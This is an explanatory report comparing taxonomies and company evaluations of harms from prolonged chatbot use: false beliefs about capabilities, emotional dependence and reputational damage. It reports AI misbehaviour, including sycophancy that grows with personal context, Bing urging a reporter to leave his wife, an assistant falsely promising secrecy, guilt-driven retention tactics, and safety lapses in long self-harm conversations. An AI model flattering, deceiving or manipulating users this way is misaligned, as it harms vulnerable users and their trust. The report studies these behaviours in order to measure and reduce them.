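# Harms from long-term chatbot use: how companies classify misunderstanding, dependence and reputational damage

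## What the three categories cover and why length of use matters

Companies that offer chatbots to the public keep lists of the harms their products can cause. Many of these harms come from a single bad answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others come from talking to the same system for hours at a stretch, or every day for months. Three of these recur: the user misjudges what the system is and can do, the user comes to depend on it emotionally, or something the system wrote or disclosed damages someone's reputation.

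The deployer, meaning whoever offers a chat system to users, is responsible for such a list. That can be the model's developer, as when OpenAI runs ChatGPT, or a bank or wellness app that licenses the model. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses the word more narrowly. It limits "deployer" to a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, and excludes personal, non-professional use. A company that develops a chatbot and markets it under its own name is a "provider". The wider sense is more useful for tracing harm, since few users know or care which company trained the model.

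A taxonomy is a list of categories with a definition for each and rules for deciding what belongs in it. OpenAI uses the word for its internal guides to difficult conversations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), these guides describe the features of such conversations and the replies the company does and does not want.

### The three categories

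Capability misunderstanding is a user's false belief about what the system is, knows, remembers or can do. Whether a belief is false depends on the product and the date. One example is the belief that a chatbot can call in a human. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a small team that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that could refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police. That month, a suicidal user would have been wrong to expect ChatGPT to send the police, and a user who threatened a neighbor might have been wrong to assume that nobody would ever read the conversation.

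Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to a machine, contributes to many of these beliefs, and knowing that a chatbot isn't human only partly protects users from it. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report from the American advocacy group Public Citizen, lists design features that encourage it, such as first-person pronouns, an "um" before an answer, and chat boxes that look just like those in messaging apps.

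The oldest evidence for that comes from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the user's words by a fixed rule, so it could answer "I am" plus any phrase with "How long have you been" plus the same phrase. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. This is the first recorded case of someone confiding in a program she knew to be simple, and *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) traces it through his later accounts.

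Emotional dependence needs a more careful boundary, because turning to a chatbot for comfort or for help with one's feelings (emotional reliance) is not harmful in itself. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. Reliance on factual advice becomes overreliance when the user accepts a wrong answer, but comfort can't be wrong in that way, and nobody can say how many hours of it are too many. They therefore look at the character of the reliance rather than the amount. A man who talks to a companion app every evening and still sees his friends is not overreliant just because of that habit. The category of emotional dependence covers overreliance and its consequences.

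Reputational harm is a loss of standing or trust, and it can affect the deployer, the user or a third party. Companies notice harm to the deployer first. Public Citizen recounts that in February 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages declaring love for a *New York Times* reporter and advising him to leave his wife. The incident embarrassed Microsoft. Users can lose standing when their confidences get out, and so can the people they discussed, such as a friend or a former boss, who may never have opened the app.

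### Causes, patterns of use and harms

Taxonomies often list causes, patterns of use and harms side by side, although they call for different evidence. A flattering reply is a cause, and reading the replies is enough to find it. Talking to a chatbot every day for reassurance is a pattern of use, which takes records over time to find. Withdrawing from one's friends is a harm, and establishing it usually takes some knowledge of the person's life outside the chat.

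*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of prolonged use into socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical risks. Its clinical category includes both worsened mental illness, which is a harm, and addictive use, which is a pattern of use. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks at release) instead mixes the user's state with the model's behavior. One of its tests is named "Emotional Reliance", after something about the user, but it scores whether the model's output follows the company's policies on unhealthy attachment, so a model could pass even if a lonely person kept talking to it for eight hours a day.

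Nguyen and colleagues deliberately separate 14 behaviors that bear on overreliance from 35 relational harms, and they count a harm only if the conversation ties it to the AI. A user's misery about a divorce, for example, doesn't count just because the user tells the chatbot about it. This separation is an improvement, but it is incomplete. "Emotional dependence" on the AI is one of the behaviors and "dependency" is one of the harms, so when the two appear together, it may be partly because the labels overlap. The behaviors also include feeling less alone, which most users would call a benefit.

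Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is one of the causes. Identifying it takes some care because agreement can be correct. A woman who complains that her manager treated her unfairly, for example, may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a reply goes along with what users assert, want or believe about themselves when it should have corrected them, added a caveat or pushed back.

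### Why length matters

Extended engagement can mean one very long conversation or many conversations with the same person over weeks or months. The effects of the two partly overlap.

Memory is the most obvious thing that builds up across many conversations. Many chatbots store facts about the user, or a summary of earlier chats, and add them to the text the model receives with each new question. Adapting replies to that material is called personalization. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 American students, about 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, with and without context from the students' chats. The requests came from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and a reply counted as sycophantic only if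 it did not even hint that the poster was at fault. Adding a profile distilled from a student's chats raised the share of sycophantic replies by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the raw conversations instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Personal content seems to increase sycophancy more than length does, though the evidence doesn't quite settle the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, tested the two separately on 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement. Each message belonged to a synthetic persona, and placing a one-paragraph profile of that persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o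 Mini. A long run of unrelated math, science and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points. However, Jain and colleagues saw two models become more agreeable after long, impersonal text. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, produced gibberish in over half of these contexts, and they excluded those cases. In both studies, at least one of the more recent models barely changed, so memory probably doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic.

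Repeated use has effects separate from those of personalization. In *Tailored to you*, a trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier sessions, a second group's had answers from an intake survey, and a third group's had neither. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization. Although five days is a short time, switching off a chatbot's memory would probably not remove the effects of repeated use.

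In some settings, users also tell the chatbot more over time. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which disclosure to a chatbot grew more personal over repeated sessions. In the survey behind *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed up 439 people, those who used a chatbot more intensively at the start reported more self-disclosure later. Early disclosure did not predict heavier use later, which counts against a simple spiral in which use and disclosure each increase the other. However, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis, using an older and perhaps less engaging chatbot, in which participants had seven five-minute chats over three weeks and disclosed less as time went on.

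Disclosure matters partly because it changes the chatbot's replies. Using simulated users, Kwok and colleagues kept the intimacy of the current message the same and varied how much the user had revealed earlier. The replies differed, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of things. These differences tracked the total amount of earlier intimate disclosure more closely than any single confession or the order of the disclosures. They lasted for several turns after the conversation returned to trivial subjects.

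Models can also follow their safeguards less reliably as a conversation gets longer, which OpenAI has acknowledged about its own models. But harm can build up even when no single reply breaks a rule. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of supportive messages that are each appropriate when read alone but over time encourage a user to withdraw from other people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem with dangerous requests. A question that looks ordinary can mean something else if the user showed signs of distress earlier in the conversation, or in a different one the week before. OpenAI therefore keeps short, temporary notes on such signs. As of May 2026, these notes covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence.

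### An invented example

The following case is invented. Nora has just moved to a new city. Every night for two months, she talks to the assistant in a meditation app, whose owner licenses the underlying model from another company. She wrongly believes that the assistant remembers everything she has told it and can alert the app's staff if she is in trouble. The app stores only a half-page summary, and no staff member reads the chats. The assistant is warm and nearly always takes her side. By the sixth week, she has stopped calling her friends, including Elise, her closest. One bad night she types that she needs somebody to check on her and waits, but nobody comes. She later publishes the whole transcript, including what she wrote about Elise's drinking and a reply in which the assistant described Elise as manipulative. A newspaper runs a story about it.

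| Fact | Kind of fact | Category | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora thinks the assistant remembers everything | False belief | Capability misunderstanding | Nobody yet |
| She waits for staff who will never come | Harm from a false belief | Capability misunderstanding | Nora |
| The replies nearly always take her side | Cause (possible sycophancy) | None by itself; may feed emotional dependence | Nobody, on this fact alone |
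| She talks to it every night | Pattern of use | None by itself; emotional reliance | Nobody, on this fact alone |
| She stops calling her friends | Harm, if the chats contributed | Emotional dependence | Nora, and to some extent her friends |
| Her own confidences are public | Harm | Reputational harm | Nora, the user |
| Elise's drinking and the word "manipulative" are public | Harm | Reputational harm | Elise, a third party |
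| The newspaper story costs the app its users' trust | Harm | Reputational harm | The app's owner, the deployer |

The entry about the friends is the least certain, because Nora had just moved and people often lose touch after a move. A count of her nightly sessions wouldn't show whether the chatbot was the cause, but the transcript might if she wrote that she no longer needed to call anyone.

The three harms also need different remedies. A plain notice that the assistant keeps only a summary and cannot alert anyone would correct both false beliefs, and might have led Nora to phone somebody that night. It would do little about the two months of evenings she spent with the app. The app's owner could protect its reputation by making transcripts harder to export, but Nora would be just as isolated. Elise needs someone to remove or correct the passage, and a complaint form inside the app would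 not help her because she has no account.

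## Classifications built from theory and expert review

Experts can build a taxonomy of chatbot harms without observing users, by reading the literature, adding risks they know from their own work, and grouping the results. Five taxonomies made this way are relevant to long-term chatbot use. They differ mainly in whether they sort harms by type, by the design feature behind them, or by what changes in the user over time. That choice determines which category each part of a case like Nora's falls into, and some parts don't fit any category.

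### From DeepMind's list to MIT's database

The earliest of the five, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT and sorts 21 risks into six areas. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, and they compiled the list between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. They collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender, as well as from civil society groups and news reports, and added some of their own. Most of the areas, such as misinformation, group risks by the kind of harm, but "human-computer interaction harms" groups them by use. It covers systems that talk with people, and the harm that comes from users "overly trusting the language model, or treating it as human-like".

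False beliefs are central to this area. People who talk with a humanlike system may wrongly infer that it has other human traits, such as empathy or "holding a coherent identity over time", and then trust it too much. In an invented example, someone who feels anxious asks for a therapist or a friend, and the system answers that it is a fully qualified therapist. Nora's belief that her assistant remembers everything is another fairly good example, since a coherent identity depends largely on memory.

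Emotional dependence barely appears. The entry's only example of psychological harm is the disappointment of someone who uses the system for a purpose it doesn't suit. Addiction comes up only in a neighboring entry on exploited trust, as something companies might deliberately cause by using the private thoughts that users reveal. Weidinger and colleagues labeled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and they labeled both of these entries "anticipated". That was reasonable in 2021, when most customer service bots and voice assistants did not yet run on language models.

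Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland later used a 2022 version of this list as the starting point for a much larger one. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for existing frameworks of AI risk and copied out the risks in each. By March 2026 they had 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They first tried to fit the risks into the 2022 categories, then changed or added categories until the scheme could hold everything relevant. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains, sorted by hazard or harm. A separate classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release.

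Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", keeps the old heading almost word for word. It covers users who treat AI systems as human, trust them or rely on them, and as a result form "inappropriate relationships with or expectations of AI systems" or fall into "emotional or material dependence". Dependence is therefore included, as it was not in 2021, but in the same subdomain as misunderstanding. A company could post a notice about what its assistant remembers and consider 5.1 covered, although, as in Nora's case, the notice would not address dependence.

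Companies' statements show this spread. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, sorts their statements by MIT's subdomains. Subdomain 5.1 includes both a warning about users who accept incorrect or incomplete outputs and a rule that AI systems must signal to users when a social interaction is simulated. A tally of companies that address 5.1 would count these as the same thing.

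### NIST's "human-AI configuration"

The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote it as voluntary guidance for organizations, with input from a public working group and public comments. NIST included only risks that had some empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative ones.

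Misunderstanding and dependence again share an entry, "Human-AI configuration". It covers interactions that can lead to a person "inappropriately anthropomorphizing" a system or experiencing "algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance, or emotional entanglement". Automation bias is excessive deference to a machine. Algorithmic aversion is the opposite mistake of refusing useful help. None of the other four schemes has an entry for too little trust, although users can also underestimate a chatbot. NIST's longer description has a single sentence on emotional entanglement, which notes that it could have negative psychological impacts.

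NIST openly labels some risks by their outcome, some by what is at risk and some by their source. For example, "data privacy" names what is at risk, while "confabulation", NIST's word for confident false output, names something the system does. Such mixed labels overlap. Nora's belief that her assistant remembered everything came from a confabulation if the assistant told her so, but it belongs under human-AI configuration if she inferred it from how familiar the assistant sounded. The two cases call for different remedies, because a developer can train a model to describe its own memory correctly, while a user's inference from a warm tone probably calls for a notice in the app.

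In a footnote, NIST offers an optional grouping that puts human-AI configuration under misuse by humans, next to weapons information and abusive content. This is odd, because a person who grows attached to a friendly chatbot is hardly misusing it. A company that adopted the grouping could easily start treating dependence as the user's fault.

The profile also lists many suggested actions, which mostly follow the working group's four topics: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release and disclosing incidents. A company could apply all four to emotional dependence, but it would have to decide for itself what to test for and what counts as an incident.

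### Sorting by time and by design

Mitchell and colleagues at Google list only effects that grow with prolonged use or don't appear without it. They group ten effects by what changes in the user: feelings and relationships (socio-affective), skills and judgment (cognitive), beliefs and values (epistemic) or health (clinical). They also state why each effect takes time. To show why this matters, they describe a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Doing so in a single conversation may reflect curiosity about the topic, but doing so over ten weekly sessions may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is about the same.

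This approach works well for dependence. The entry "affective dependence & social displacement" is defined as "Emotional reliance on AI, hindering human relationships". The definition includes the damage, so it excludes harmless comfort. A separate entry, "parasocial attachment", covers users who form humanlike bonds with the AI and "ascribe relationship status to it". Under these definitions, a man who calls his chatbot his girlfriend but still sees his friends would be attached but not dependent.

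Misunderstanding fits this list less well. The closest entry, "over-reliance & miscalibrated trust", is about deferring to the AI's outputs and overestimating "their benefit and the AI's overall competence". Nora's mistake was about memory, and she may have made it on her first evening. A list restricted to slow effects will tend to miss a false belief like hers, which can form at once even if its consequences take two months to appear.

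Mitchell and colleagues drew on research in psychology, human-computer interaction and other fields, but don't describe a systematic search. They cite published work for each effect in a column headed "Documented in", but some of that work is about other technologies. Their sources for parasocial attachment include a 1956 paper on mass media audiences, and for the loss of skills they cite a 2008 study of GPS navigation. This work gives good reason to expect the same effects from chatbots, but it doesn't include observations of chatbot users.

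The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, starts from the product instead of the user. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 "dark patterns", deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. For example, some websites let visitors accept cookies with one click but require several steps to decline. The CDT team reviewed hundreds of existing taxonomies of such patterns, from fields such as websites, games and social media. They kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots, worked out how each might look there, collected examples and grouped the patterns into five areas.

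Several of the patterns can cause misunderstanding. "Playacting" means that a chatbot "pretends to have memories, emotions, or personal experiences". "Unrealistic product presentation" means marketing a chatbot as having abilities it lacks. "Just between you and us" is a false promise of privacy. When the team told Meta's assistant that they wanted to share a secret, it promised not to tell anyone, although company staff may read such chats.

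The 37 entries are designs, so dependence, which is a consequence, is not among them. Its likely causes appear under "false social and emotional connection" and include sycophancy, shaming users who try to leave, and "referencing a user's past expressions of loneliness" to keep the conversation going.

An advantage of sorting by design feature is that each entry is something a product team can change. Replika, a companion app, rewards users who log in on consecutive days. Its owner could remove that reward without first establishing whether it makes anyone dependent. Joshi and colleagues also recommend that companies let conversations end naturally and offer a version of the chatbot without the social and emotional layers, possibly as the default.

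However, a list made by transferring patterns from other products will include some that nobody has yet found in chatbots. Joshi and colleagues write that they have no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and that nobody has yet seen a chatbot company make users pay to keep what they already have. Other patterns have been measured. Joshi and colleagues cite a study of companion apps in which the chatbot responded to 37 percent of attempted goodbyes by trying to prolong the conversation through guilt or fear of missing out. The 37 patterns also include hallucinations, which are usually an unintended technical fault. Joshi and colleagues defend including them because intent makes little difference to the user. Intent does affect the remedy, though, since a company can't simply switch off hallucinations as it can a login reward.

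### Three cases in five schemes

Suppose Nora is now so attached to the assistant that she confides only in it. The table shows where this attachment, her false belief about memory and the published transcript fit in each scheme. None of the five groups has classified these cases, so the placements are based on the wording of their definitions.

| Scheme | Sorts by | False belief about memory | Exclusive attachment | Embarrassing published transcript |
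|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Mostly kind of harm | Overreliance or unsafe use | Same entry, but only by stretching it | No slot |
| NIST | Outcome, object or source | Human-AI configuration, or confabulation if the assistant claimed the memory | Human-AI configuration ("emotional entanglement") | No slot for lost standing; data privacy covers Elise's personal details |
| Slattery and colleagues | Hazard or harm | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | No slot for lost standing; 2.1, on privacy, is the nearest |
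| Mitchell and colleagues | Change in the user over time | Over-reliance and miscalibrated trust, loosely | Affective dependence and social displacement | No slot |
| Joshi and colleagues | Design feature | Playacting, if the assistant pretended to remember | No slot for the attachment itself; several for its causes | "Personal information public", but only if the app exposed it |

Two of the schemes have no category for harms from the transcript. The privacy risks in the 2021 list concern data that a model leaks or infers, and information that a chatbot gets its user to reveal. Mitchell and colleagues discuss privacy as a problem for researchers who collect people's chats.

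The NIST and MIT privacy categories cover part of the case, because Elise's drinking is a sensitive detail that she never agreed to have published. The assistant also called her manipulative, which could lose her just as many friends, but the categories don't cover that because it is a judgment about her rather than private data.

Whether CDT's entry applies depends on how the transcript became public. Its example is Meta's AI app, where many people who pressed the "share" button did not realize that anyone could then find their conversation. The entry would fit if Nora had made her transcript public by the same mistake. She published it on purpose, so the entry doesn't fit, even though Elise is equally exposed either way.

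None of the five classifications has a category for damage to the app's owner. NIST's general AI framework of 2023 mentions harm to an organization's reputation, but none of the 12 risks in its generative AI profile is about it. The lists leave it out mainly because their compilers mostly wanted to know what AI does to people and society. A company that adopts one of these lists will have to add its own category for reputation, and should probably keep its own losses separate from Nora's and Elise's.

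### What expert lists can and cannot establish

Expert review produces broad coverage. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected addressed 8 of their 24 subdomains on average, so a company that relied on a typical one would miss about two thirds of the subdomains. The broadest addressed 20. Their search excluded frameworks limited to one category of risk, so a taxonomy devoted to emotional dependence would not have qualified. This may be one reason why dependence still shares a subdomain with false expectations.

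Searching different sources produces different groups of harm. Markham, Remfry and colleagues reviewed journalism alongside academic work from 2024 and 2025 for *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*. Its 11 groups include "overdependency and addiction" and "impact on real relationships", so someone could record Nora's nightly habit and her lost friendships separately.

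A common list also gives this field the shared vocabulary it needs. Slattery and colleagues point to what psychologists call the "jingle-jangle" fallacies, where one name covers different things or one thing has different names. NIST uses "over-reliance" mostly to mean trusting output too much, whereas MIT's "overreliance" includes emotional attachment. For Mitchell and colleagues, an "epistemic" effect is a change in the user's beliefs or values, but *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for humanlike AI, uses "epistemic harm" for a model's behavior, namely affirming false beliefs to stay agreeable. A shared reference number such as 5.1 doesn't remove these differences, but it lets two companies debate the same definition.

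Shared wording can make the evidence look stronger than it is. All five lists have an entry on people treating chatbots as human or on chatbots posing as human. But the four later lists all cite Weidinger and colleagues, and MIT's categories developed directly from that work, so some of the agreement was carried over from the earlier list, not reached independently.

Much of the underlying literature also consists of argument rather than observation. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) collects the harms that ethicists attribute to humanlike chatbots, including overreliance, delayed help-seeking and emotional dependency. The mechanisms are plausible. For instance, a chatbot that simulates care may lead people to disclose more and be less wary. But the review finds that this literature doesn't support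 a general verdict for or against humanlike design. Much depends on whether the company discloses what the system is and whether users knowingly treat the relationship as make-believe. A taxonomy entry can't include all these conditions, so it tends to seem more settled than the arguments behind it.

None of these lists can show how often a harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues report how many frameworks mention a risk, which measures how much attention authors give it, and they state that their database does not capture likelihood or severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tries to fill part of that gap with a Delphi study, a structured survey of experts that usually runs over several rounds. It asked 272 experts to assess risks in MIT's categories. One respondent found it hard to imagine that the harm from overreliance would be negligible or minor, given the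 problems already seen. Another put the responsibility on deployers, who may have reasons to ignore measures that work. Judgments like these can help a company decide what to look at first. To find out what share of its nightly users have withdrawn from their friends, the company needs other evidence, such as users' own accounts or records of real conversations.

The lists also don't show that two people would classify the same case the same way. In a trial run, two members of the MIT team agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 articles, but only one reviewer assigned each risk to a category, discussing it with the others where necessary. The definitions leave room for disagreement. Subdomain 5.1 mentions that overreliance can compromise autonomy, and subdomain 5.2 is called "Loss of human agency and autonomy". If Nora lets the assistant decide whether she should answer Elise's messages, one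 rater could reasonably choose 5.1 and another 5.2. It would be easy to measure how often this happens by having two outsiders classify the same hundred cases. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run such a test.

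## The categories chat companies write down and test

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time when they rated a chatbot's replies as desirable or undesirable. It did not ask them to sort risks into categories. A company needs ratings of replies because defining a risk doesn't establish how a model should respond to it. If a user writes that she prefers ChatGPT to her friends, the company has to decide what a good answer looks like, train the model to give it, and check that it does.

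OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publish much of their work on harm categories and tests in system cards and blog posts. Both score replies about suicide and self-harm in detail. OpenAI also scores replies related to emotional dependence. The companies cover misunderstanding and reputational damage mostly through tests they designed for other purposes.

### How OpenAI builds a category

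In October 2025, OpenAI set out five steps for improving ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. The company maps possible harms, begins to measure them, asks outside specialists to review its definitions and policies, changes the model or the product, and then measures again.

The first step produced a taxonomy of emotional reliance that separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations. The term "emotional reliance" is milder than its definition, which describes overreliance. The definition is hard to apply because harm to the rest of a user's life shows in the chat only if she mentions it.

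OpenAI measures heightened attachment using data from real conversations, user research and tests. The company estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of it, so real conversations alone would provide too few relevant examples. OpenAI therefore also assembles difficult test conversations and runs them before it releases a model.

For the outside review, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal replies, analyzed or rated different models' replies, or gave general advice. The same pool supplied both the ideal replies and the ratings, so the ratings are less independent than ratings from clinicians outside the project would be. OpenAI then trained the model further and changed the product, for instance by adding reminders to take a break and passing sensitive conversations to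 safer models.

One published example shows the behavior OpenAI wants. A user tells ChatGPT that he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks him, then says it is there to add to what people give him, not replace them, and that he deserves connection with others too. It ends by asking what makes talking to it easier. The question might help him see why he avoids people, but it also invites him to keep chatting. The CDT team recommends letting conversations end naturally, so the question is questionable by its standard.

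Clinicians could reasonably differ over such a reply, and some of their 71 to 77 percent agreement would be expected by chance. Two raters who each marked half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50 percent of the time. If each marked only a fifth undesirable at random, they would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. OpenAI's figures would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if the raters marked half the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they marked a fifth. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't report what share of replies the clinicians marked undesirable.

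### What the 2025 scores measured

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of August 15, 2025 with the October 3 update. Each model's score is the share of its outputs that did not break OpenAI's policy, as graded by a language model. On the emotional reliance test, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. On the mental health test, which covers isolated delusions, psychosis and mania, it rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

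OpenAI built the August tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The scores therefore don't mean that ChatGPT mishandled half of its conversations with attached users. Such tests can show whether particular faults have been fixed, but they tend to favor the new model, because they target the old model's faults and may miss any that are new.

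OpenAI also estimated the improvement from real traffic and by having clinicians compare the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model. The table shows the drop in undesired replies measured by each method. The last column converts the automated scores into a drop in failures. For emotional reliance, failures fell from 49.3 to 2.4 percent.

| Area | Real traffic, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated test, against August GPT-5 |
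|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 95% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 90% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in all three areas. This is odd for emotional reliance, because OpenAI had already said that the August version of GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o there. If all three methods measured the same thing, the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the largest gain. The methods used different sets of conversations, which may explain part of the gap. A model that checks replies against a written policy may also accept some that a psychiatrist would not.

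The 0.976 score measures compliance with OpenAI's policy, and the agreement rate also suggests that clinicians might approve of fewer replies. If two clinicians each approved 97.6 percent of a set of replies, they would have to agree on at least 95 percent of it, but OpenAI's clinicians agreed on far less. This doesn't prove the grader wrong, because the clinicians' set included replies from an older model.

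### From single replies to whole conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that violated the safeguards after many more messages. Two months later, the company estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable on a new set of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

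A test that grades only one reply can easily miss this kind of decline. OpenAI's standard tests give the model a fixed dialogue and grade only the final answer, so they don't show how the model's own earlier replies affect its later ones. The company's newer multi-turn evaluations use a simulated user who responds to what the model has just written, and every reply in the conversation counts toward the score.

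OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, includes results from these simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, scored 0.961 on emotional reliance and 0.901 on self-harm. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, had scored 0.989 and 0.967. Only the drop on self-harm was statistically significant.

OpenAI saw no rise in undesired replies when it tried the new model with real users. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may be more difficult than real ones, or the live trial may have been too small or too coarse to detect a change in something so rare.

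By then, OpenAI had moved its published emotional reliance test for adults from fixed dialogues to these simulations. The change makes sense for a pattern that develops through an exchange, but the 0.976 of 2025 and the 0.961 of 2026 come from different tests, so the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse. In September 2026, two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as their predecessors in the simulations, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

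Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes suicide and self-harm tests using both single prompts and multi-turn conversations. The model gave a harmless reply to 99.30 percent of single prompts that might indicate risk, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60 percent of the multi-turn conversations.

Both figures are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer places before the user's conversation. Other companies receive Claude this way through Anthropic's API, the interface for building products on it. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, a system prompt raised the two scores to 100 and 94 percent.

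Scores on the single-prompt test had been near the maximum for some time. Anthropic reported that three Claude 4.5 models scored between 98.6 and 99.3 percent on requests involving clear risk, which left little room to measure improvement. The multi-turn test is much harder. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including goals and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The experts also read transcripts, and found that Claude sometimes treated self-harm as an effective coping strategy or confirmed users' fears about seeking help. These replies still discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, so a test that only checked whether a reply mentioned a hotline would have passed them.

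Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch to correct some of this. It had used the same remedy for the previous model in June 2026, when it reported some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm. That prompt would not apply to the meditation app in Nora's case. The app's owner would have to write separate safety instructions, as Anthropic encourages developers to do, and the claude.ai score wouldn't measure how well those instructions worked.

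The multi-turn scores come from a small sample. Anthropic gives a margin of 14 points either way for the 60 percent score, which would imply about 50 conversations if it is an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval. The improvement on the earlier Mythos 5, which scored 54 percent, could easily be due to chance, but the difference made by the system prompt is too large for chance to explain.

Anthropic's 60 percent also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.901, so the gap doesn't show that Claude is much worse. OpenAI counts the share of replies that comply, while Anthropic counts the share of conversations with no inappropriate behavior at any point. If every conversation had ten replies and each reply had an independent 95 percent chance of being fine, about 60 percent of conversations (0.95 to the tenth power) would be fine throughout. By the same arithmetic, a compliance rate of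 0.901 would leave only 35 percent of conversations without a violation. Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share for OpenAI would be higher. The two companies also use different simulated users and rules.

For a person in danger, Anthropic's way of counting seems better, since one bad reply out of thirty can be the one that matters. Dependence is harder for either method to capture if the grader looks only for bad replies, because every message can be appropriate when read alone, as in Nguyen and colleagues' example. A grader would have to judge where the whole conversation was leading the user.

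### Following risk from one conversation to the next

A grader who reads a whole conversation still can't see earlier ones, in which the user may have written about wanting to die. OpenAI carries such warning signs into later chats through temporary notes called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and OpenAI doesn't use them for general personalization. Mental health professionals advised the company on when to create a note and how long to take it into account.

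In OpenAI's tests of risk that spread over several conversations, safe replies by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Related training improved safe replies in single long conversations by 50 and 16 percent, respectively. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI doesn't give. An improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent, or from 20 to 30.

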